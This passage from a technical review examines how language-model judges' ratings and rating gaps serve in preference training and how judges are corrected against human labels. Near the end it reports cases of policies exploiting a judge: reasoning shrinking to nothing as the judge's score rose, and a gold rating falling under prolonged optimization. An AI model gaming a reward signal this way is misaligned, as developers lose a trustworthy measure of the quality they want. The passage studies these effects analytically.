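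The comparison's starting point also looks weak. With β₁ at 1, the offset for a gap of 2 is only 0.2, so RDPO is almost the same as plain DPO. That version scored 11.7% in the tuning experiment, below the untrained model's 15.1%. The training settings seem to have made near-plain DPO lower Zephyr's score, and part of RDPO's gain may come from counteracting this.

A weaker drift penalty could also explain RDPO's gain. In RDPO's theorem, the effective penalty is ββ₁/(β + β₁), which is 0.05 at the chosen settings, half of DPO's 0.1. Running DPO with β at 0.05 would help show whether the ratings or the weaker penalty produced the gain. The test would not be conclusive, because β also multiplies the size of each update in most DPO-style losses, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out.

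The evaluation also has limits. If Claude and GPT-4 both favor long or neatly formatted answers, a model that learns this preference from GPT-4's ratings will win more comparisons without becoming more useful. The error bars on the individual results account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs, which may have affected the MMPO results.

Viano and colleagues then corrupted the ratings by swapping the two scores in 10% or 30% of pairs, which reverses the sign of the gap but leaves the preference unchanged. Llama's win rate fell quickly as the share of swapped pairs rose when β₁ was 1/40, but hardly changed when β₁ was 1/10. Random noise in the ratings had similar effects.

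The paper rightly presents this as evidence of robustness. But swapping 30% of the gaps lowers the average offset by 60% and gives nearly a third of the pairs an offset in the wrong direction. If the trained model is still about as good, the exact sizes of the gaps can't have mattered much.

### Constant, rank-only and shuffled margins

An offset might improve training even if its size carried no information, for example by keeping the model learning from pairs it already orders correctly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses no ratings and either derives offsets from the starting model's probabilities or uses one constant. Researchers can test what rating gaps contribute by replacing them with a constant offset, with offsets that preserve only the order of the gaps, or with gaps shuffled at random among the pairs.

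Chittepu and colleagues tested the first two on UltraFeedback, training Llama 3.2 3B with six random seeds per method. Their rank-only version was the method described earlier, which trains only on which of two pairs has the larger gap. Its loss uses the model's current margin on the smaller-gap pair as the offset for the larger-gap pair.

| Offset in the DPO loss | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | RewardBench |
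|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.7% | 75.5 |
| 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 11.7% | 75.8 |
| Rating gap | 61.3% | 12.4% | 77.5 |
| None, but gap used as a weight | 53.7% | 11.0% | 77.1 |
| Rank-only, random pairs | 62.4% | 14.2% | 78.9 |

A constant offset of 1 raised the win rate less than half as much as the rating gaps did, so having an offset doesn't explain the whole benefit. But the constant was probably too small for a fair test. If the gaps in Kim and colleagues' data were whole numbers, they averaged at least 1.9, and a constant of 2 might have done better.

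The judge for the win rates also favored the rating gaps. It was UltraRM, a reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback ratings that supplied the offsets. UltraRM agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of prompts. On AlpacaEval, the rating gaps' advantage over a constant offset was 0.7 points, within the margin of error.

The rank-only version did at least as well as the version that used the actual gaps on all three measures. This is the most direct evidence that training doesn't require accurate gaps between a judge's ratings, as long as the judge can tell larger differences from smaller ones. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because strong preferences also appeared more often in the rank-only training data. Weighting by the gap has a similar effect to showing strong preferences more often, but it did not help much here.

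Chittepu and colleagues also ran a smaller trial with real replies from a judge. They sampled 5,000 preferences and asked GPT-4.1-mini which of two pairs had the larger difference. The model trained on its replies beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the model trained on rating gaps and 53.1% for the one trained on a constant. On AlpacaEval, the three models scored 11.1%, 10.4% and 8.4%, and plain DPO scored 7.7%. The difference between the first two is again within the margin of error. GPT-4.1-mini is newer than the judges that produced the ratings, so the better result may come from the judge rather than the form of the question.

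*ResponseRank* found a similar pattern with reward models. Learning from rankings of preference strength beat plain Bradley–Terry training, even when each ranking contained only two pairs. Using the average strength of people's preferences directly as soft labels raised the score by 0.3 points on held-out data from the same source and lowered it by 0.4 points on RewardBench. Neither change was statistically significant.

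Other studies have produced conflicting results even on whether strong preferences should count for more. Weighting pairs by strength helped the reward models of Wang and colleagues but hardly improved the DPO models of Chittepu and colleagues. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) takes margins from a reward model and reports gains on summaries from giving more weight to pairs with small margins. Strong preferences are more likely to be correct, but a model may have more to learn from close ones, so either approach could help depending on the data. An improvement from either weighting is therefore poor evidence that the margins are accurate.

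Two experiments come close to shuffling the gaps. In the test with swapped scores, the better-tuned version of RDPO performed almost as well as it did with the original scores. In the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues described earlier, moving every human strength label up or down one level left the RewardBench score unchanged. A full shuffle would give each pair the gap of some other pair while keeping the preferences and the average offset the same. If a model trained that way did as well as one trained on the real gaps, the judge's estimates of how much better each answer is would have contributed nothing to the result.

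## Correcting or training the judge against reference labels

Most of the methods above need only a prompt and the judge's own output. A developer who also has trusted scores for some of the answers can measure how the judge's scores differ from them, and then adjust the judge's later scores or train the judge to give better ones.

If correcting or training a judge against reference labels works, that doesn't show that a prompt alone would have been enough. Suppose a developer finds that answers the judge rates 8 get an average of 3 out of 5 from people. The developer needed people's ratings to learn this, and it holds for the judge, prompt and kind of answer in the sample. The correction also matches the judge's scores to the reference labels rather than to the oracle reward. If people space their ratings unevenly, a perfect correction will reproduce the uneven spacing.

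### A correction worked by hand

*Post-hoc correction* leaves the judge unchanged and converts its scores with a rule learned from labeled cases. Suppose a judge has rated 40 answers on a scale from 1 to 10, using only four different ratings and giving each one to ten answers. People have rated the same answers from 1 to 5.

| Judge's rating | Average human rating | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
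| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The human average is higher for a rating of 7 than for an 8, probably by chance. Isotonic regression, a standard method, finds the closest fit that never falls as the judge's rating rises, so it gives 7 and 8 the same score. Equal steps in the judge's rating then become steps of 1, 0 and 1.5 points.

The rule can't correct a wrong ordering. If the judge gives a poor answer a 9 and a good one an 8, the corrected scores are 4.5 and 3, which are still in the wrong order and now further apart. A strictly increasing rule preserves every ranking, so it leaves best-of-n selection unchanged. A rule with a flat stretch, like this one, can also create ties.

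### What rescaling repairs

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 correction methods on five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. Their main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller open models. Fourteen methods significantly improved on the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. The methods that could reorder answers didn't improve the ranking either.

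*Quantile matching*, which gives each judge score the human score at the same percentile, did best overall. If 30% of the judge's ratings are 3 or lower and 30% of the human ratings are 2 or lower, a 3 becomes a 2. The method reduced the median error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%.

Quantile matching uses only the overall distributions of the judge's ratings and the human ratings, and ignores which human rating belongs to which answer. A judge that rated at random would end up with the same spread of scores as people, but the gaps between its scores would not predict differences in human ratings. With a judge of middling accuracy, the gaps are larger than the average differences in human ratings. For example, if both sets of ratings follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.5, two answers whose matched scores differ by 2 points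 will differ by only 1 point, on average, in their human ratings.

Ordinary regression allows for the judge's errors by shrinking its scores toward the average, but this leaves them more tightly bunched than human ratings. An imperfect judge's scores can have the right spread or the right expected gaps between them, but not both. In the comparison by Subasic and colleagues, isotonic regression cut the median error by 26% but made the distribution of scores 9% less like the human one.

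Correcting the overall level of the scores may also leave little information about individual answers. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge setups with ratings by people experienced in the relevant occupation, who scored AI responses to workplace tasks. On the nine-point scale, a 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The workers found 61.1% of responses acceptable, while the share that the judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

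Correction largely removed the differences in average score, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Guessing the workers' average every time would give a typical error of about 1.9 points, and the best corrected judge would reduce that to about 1.8. Each response had only one worker's rating, so noise in the ratings would have kept even a perfect judge from explaining close to 100% of the variation.

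In the same study, Lyu and Thompson trained a simple model without a judge, using 36,649 of the ratings and only the words in each response. It ordered 64.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.8% for the best judge, counting ties as half correct. The model may have learned to recognize which AI system wrote a response, since the same systems appeared in the training and test data.

### Using the judge's reasons

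Suppose a judge gives two answers a rating of 7 and explains that one is a little long and the other cites a source that doesn't exist. A correction rule that uses only the ratings must give both answers the same score, but one that also uses the explanations can learn that people penalize invented sources more heavily.

Sahoo and colleagues built such a rule. It turns the judge's written reasons into an embedding and predicts the human rating with a linear formula:

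corrected score = w · embedding + v × judge's rating + c

The regression fits the weights w and v and the constant c to the labeled cases. If w and c are zero and v is 1, the formula returns the judge's original rating, so the regression can in principle keep that rating if the reasons don't help. The correction can change the ranking because two answers with the same rating can now get different scores.

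| Judge and type of answer | Squared error, before and after | Rank correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B, summaries | 6.35 → 2.63 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 4.70 → 2.70 | 0.21 → 0.18 |
| Prometheus 7B, chatbot answers | 2.23 → 1.43 | 0.15 → 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chatbot answers | 2.19 → 1.37 | 0.19 → 0.24 |

The errors fell sharply, but mostly because the raw ratings were so far off. Based on the paper's counts of human ratings, always guessing the average human rating would give a squared error of about 2.87 for the summaries and 1.56 for the chatbot answers, and the corrected judges did only slightly better. The ranking improved for the chatbot answers and got slightly worse for the summaries.

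The judges' reasons helped more when Sahoo and colleagues trained a version of the regression to choose between two answers. Compared with the judges' separate ratings, this version raised accuracy on Offset Bias from 65% to 78% for Prometheus and from 62% to 80% for Llama. The worse answers in that dataset were made by inserting errors into fluent text, so the regression may have learned how a judge describes that kind of fault. On Nectar, where the reference labels are GPT-4's rankings, accuracy rose from 63% to 71% for Prometheus but fell from 64% to 63.5% for Llama. The reasons can thus add to what the ratings show about which answer is better, but a developer would have to test whether they do on a given task.

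### Win rates instead of gaps

Sood proposes using the rating gap to estimate how often one system would beat another, rather than treating it as an amount of quality. The developer gets reference labels for a small sample of pairs of answers, learns how often the first answer wins at each size of gap, applies those rates to all the prompts, and averages the results.

For example, suppose the labeled sample shows that the higher-rated answer wins 80% of the time and that ties split evenly. On the full set of prompts, the judge rates system A higher on 40%, the same on 50% and lower on 10%. The estimated win rate for A is

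0.4 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 59%

Counting the judge's own preferences as correct would have given 65%.

Sood suggests a logistic curve, σ(β × gap), which also uses the size of the gap. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward margin of β times the rating gap, so fitting β to the labels sets the unit that the ratings lack. In the public sample described earlier, where scores run from 0 to 1, the fitted β was 4.26. A gap of 0.1 therefore gives the higher-rated item a 60% chance of winning, and a gap of 0.5 gives it an 89% chance.

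Estimating an average win rate requires less accuracy from the judge than setting a reward margin does. If two pairs with a gap of 0.1 have true win probabilities of 40% and 80%, predicting 60% for both is wrong for each pair but gives the right average. Sood proves that the estimate approaches the true win rate as data accumulate, provided the learned curve approaches the right average for each gap. Using 4.26 times the gap as a training margin would require it to be right for individual pairs.

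The evidence for the method is still thin. The fitted curve had an average squared error of 0.223, while predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.25. Most of the pairs combined answers to different prompts, and Sood didn't compare any estimated win rate with a true one. Ties also limit what the method can detect. When the judge compared a system with a near-copy, it tied on 12 of 14 prompts. When it compared the system with a version that had a different prompt, it tied on 9 of 15 and slightly favored the one with the lower average reference score.

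A win rate also doesn't measure how much each win matters, which is why Whitfill and Slocum asked for payments. Sood accepts that decisions about safety thresholds or costs need more than win rates.

### A calibrated probability as the reward

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a judge can report the probability that an answer is correct, and labels can show whether these probabilities are accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used such a probability as the reward in reinforcement learning. Its judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added output layer that assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. The layer was trained for general decision-making, without any reward-model data.

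The judge reads a problem and a solution and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then apply a correction with two parameters, which they fitted on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models:

reward = σ(1.04 × log-odds − 0.56)

The formula lowers a probability of 0.80 to 0.71, and 0.50 to 0.36. It is strictly increasing, so it can't change which of two solutions looks more likely to be correct.

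Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps, changing only the reward between runs. They included a random reward because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries no information.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary Qwen judge, from its token probabilities | 75.5% |
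| New judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The new judge was almost exactly as useful as the reference answers, although it never saw them. This is strong evidence that a judge's numbers can be used to train a model, but weaker evidence that calibration explains the result. The ordinary judge got the same two-parameter correction, its result was within the margin of error of the new judge's, and no run used either judge's uncorrected probabilities. Each result also comes from a single training run.

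A judge's calibration could fail as training changes the kinds of answers the model writes. On 25,600 answers produced during training, the new judge's calibration error was 0.074, versus 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the model was learning to exploit the judge's errors.

The correction failed on harder problems. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only problems that the starting model usually got wrong. The judge gave the model's solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The model still improved to 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for a model trained with the answer key, a difference that was also within the margin of error.

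One hundred steps may be too few to reveal some problems. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a model trained against a judge that had itself been trained to judge. A separate gold rating of the model's answers peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a model trained against an untrained judge was rated 542. In that study, the judge that was most accurate on a fixed test did not always produce the best model.

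A probability of correctness, like the probability of "yes" described earlier, does little to separate two good answers. On two benchmarks of preferred and rejected answers, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs predicted the preferences more accurately than Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge did.

### Training the judge to match ratings

Developers can also penalize a judge during its own training when its numbers are wrong. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that reasons about two answers, then rates the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5 and gives a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

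*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar judge that the company Gnani.AI built but has not released. In training, the judge earns 4 points for preferring the right answer, loses points according to how far its ranking and helpfulness scores are from the labels, and loses another half point if its ranking and helpfulness scores contradict each other. If it prefers the right answer but its ranking score and one helpfulness score are each off by one, it earns 3.1 points. This trains the judge for rating calibration, whereas Agnihotri and Kapoor aimed for probability calibration.

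In 78% of cases, the judge preferred the same answer in all its attempts at a pair. Rewarding only the preference would have taught it nothing in these cases, but the penalties still gave it something to learn from. Training also brought the distribution of ranking scores much closer to that of the labels, mainly because a separate term rewarded balance.

The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. RM-Bench tests whether a judge picks the better answer, not whether its numerical ratings are accurate. Raj and colleagues report no version trained without the calibration penalties, so the effect of those penalties is unknown. Most of the labels came from another language model, Gemini Flash, and the company has not checked the judge against people's preferences in Indian languages.

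Training a model against this judge raised the model's score on a programming benchmark by 13.2 points and on a broad knowledge test by 8.8. But on tasks that required copying a short phrase from a text, scores fell by 24 to 38 points because the model began wrapping the phrase in a full sentence. When Raj and colleagues added a bonus for short reasoning, the average length of the model's reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. Training the judge carefully on numerical labels therefore didn't make its score a safe substitute for everything the developers wanted.

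### How many labels, and for which tasks

The number of labels needed depends mostly on how much the correction has to learn. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) got useful results from 16 labels with temperature scaling, which changes only how confident a judge's probabilities are. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested linear rescaling of ratings, which learns two numbers, and found no reliable gain with fewer than about 40 labels. In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), a correction of the judge's whole distribution of ratings did nearly as well with 100 labels as with the full dataset.

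| Method | Labels |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (Afrin and Shihab) | 16 |
| Straight-line rescaling (*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*) | About 40 before gains are reliable |
| Quantile matching and similar methods (Subasic and colleagues) | 100 to 200 |
| Regression on written reasons (Sahoo and colleagues) | 68 to 839 for a gain, 680 to 8,390 in the main tests |
| Two-parameter correction of a trained judge (Agnihotri and Kapoor) | 1,024, though about 100 sufficed in tests without training |
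| Training the judge itself (Raj and colleagues) | 262,834 examples, with each pair in both orders |

More labels help the simplest methods very little. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, using the whole pool of labels instead of a tenth of it reduced the error by only 4.3% on average. With plenty of labels, retraining the judge can work better than correcting it. Sahoo and colleagues found that fine-tuned judges beat the regression on Nectar, while the regression did better on Offset Bias when labels were scarce.

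No method can guarantee that a correction will hold on a new task without labels from that task. Suppose answers that a judge scores 0.8 are correct 75% of the time on one task and 25% of the time on another, and nothing else distinguishes the tasks. Any single corrected value will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on one of them. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this result.

They also tested 1,176 transfers from one task to another, mostly with small judges. A two-parameter correction fitted on the first task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task. In *Human-Residual Steering*, a correction moved to another dataset still improved on the raw judge, but its average error was 0.850, compared with 0.473 when the labels came from the same dataset.

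Whether a correction transfers also depends on the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor took the corrections they had fitted on mathematics and applied them to four other kinds of problem. The table gives the calibration error before and after correction.

| Task | New judge | Ordinary Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
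| Graduate-level science | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

On every task, the correction helped the new judge and hurt the ordinary judge. Even the new judge remained poorly calibrated on programming until 100 labeled programming answers reduced its error to 0.090.

Some tasks may be too varied for any single correction. BiGGen Bench has a separate rubric for each question, and none of the methods that Subasic and colleagues tested worked well on it. They recommend fitting a new correction for each task and each judge. A new version of the same judge may also need its own correction, since average scores shifted a lot between versions of Claude Sonnet in Sunkavalli's essay study.
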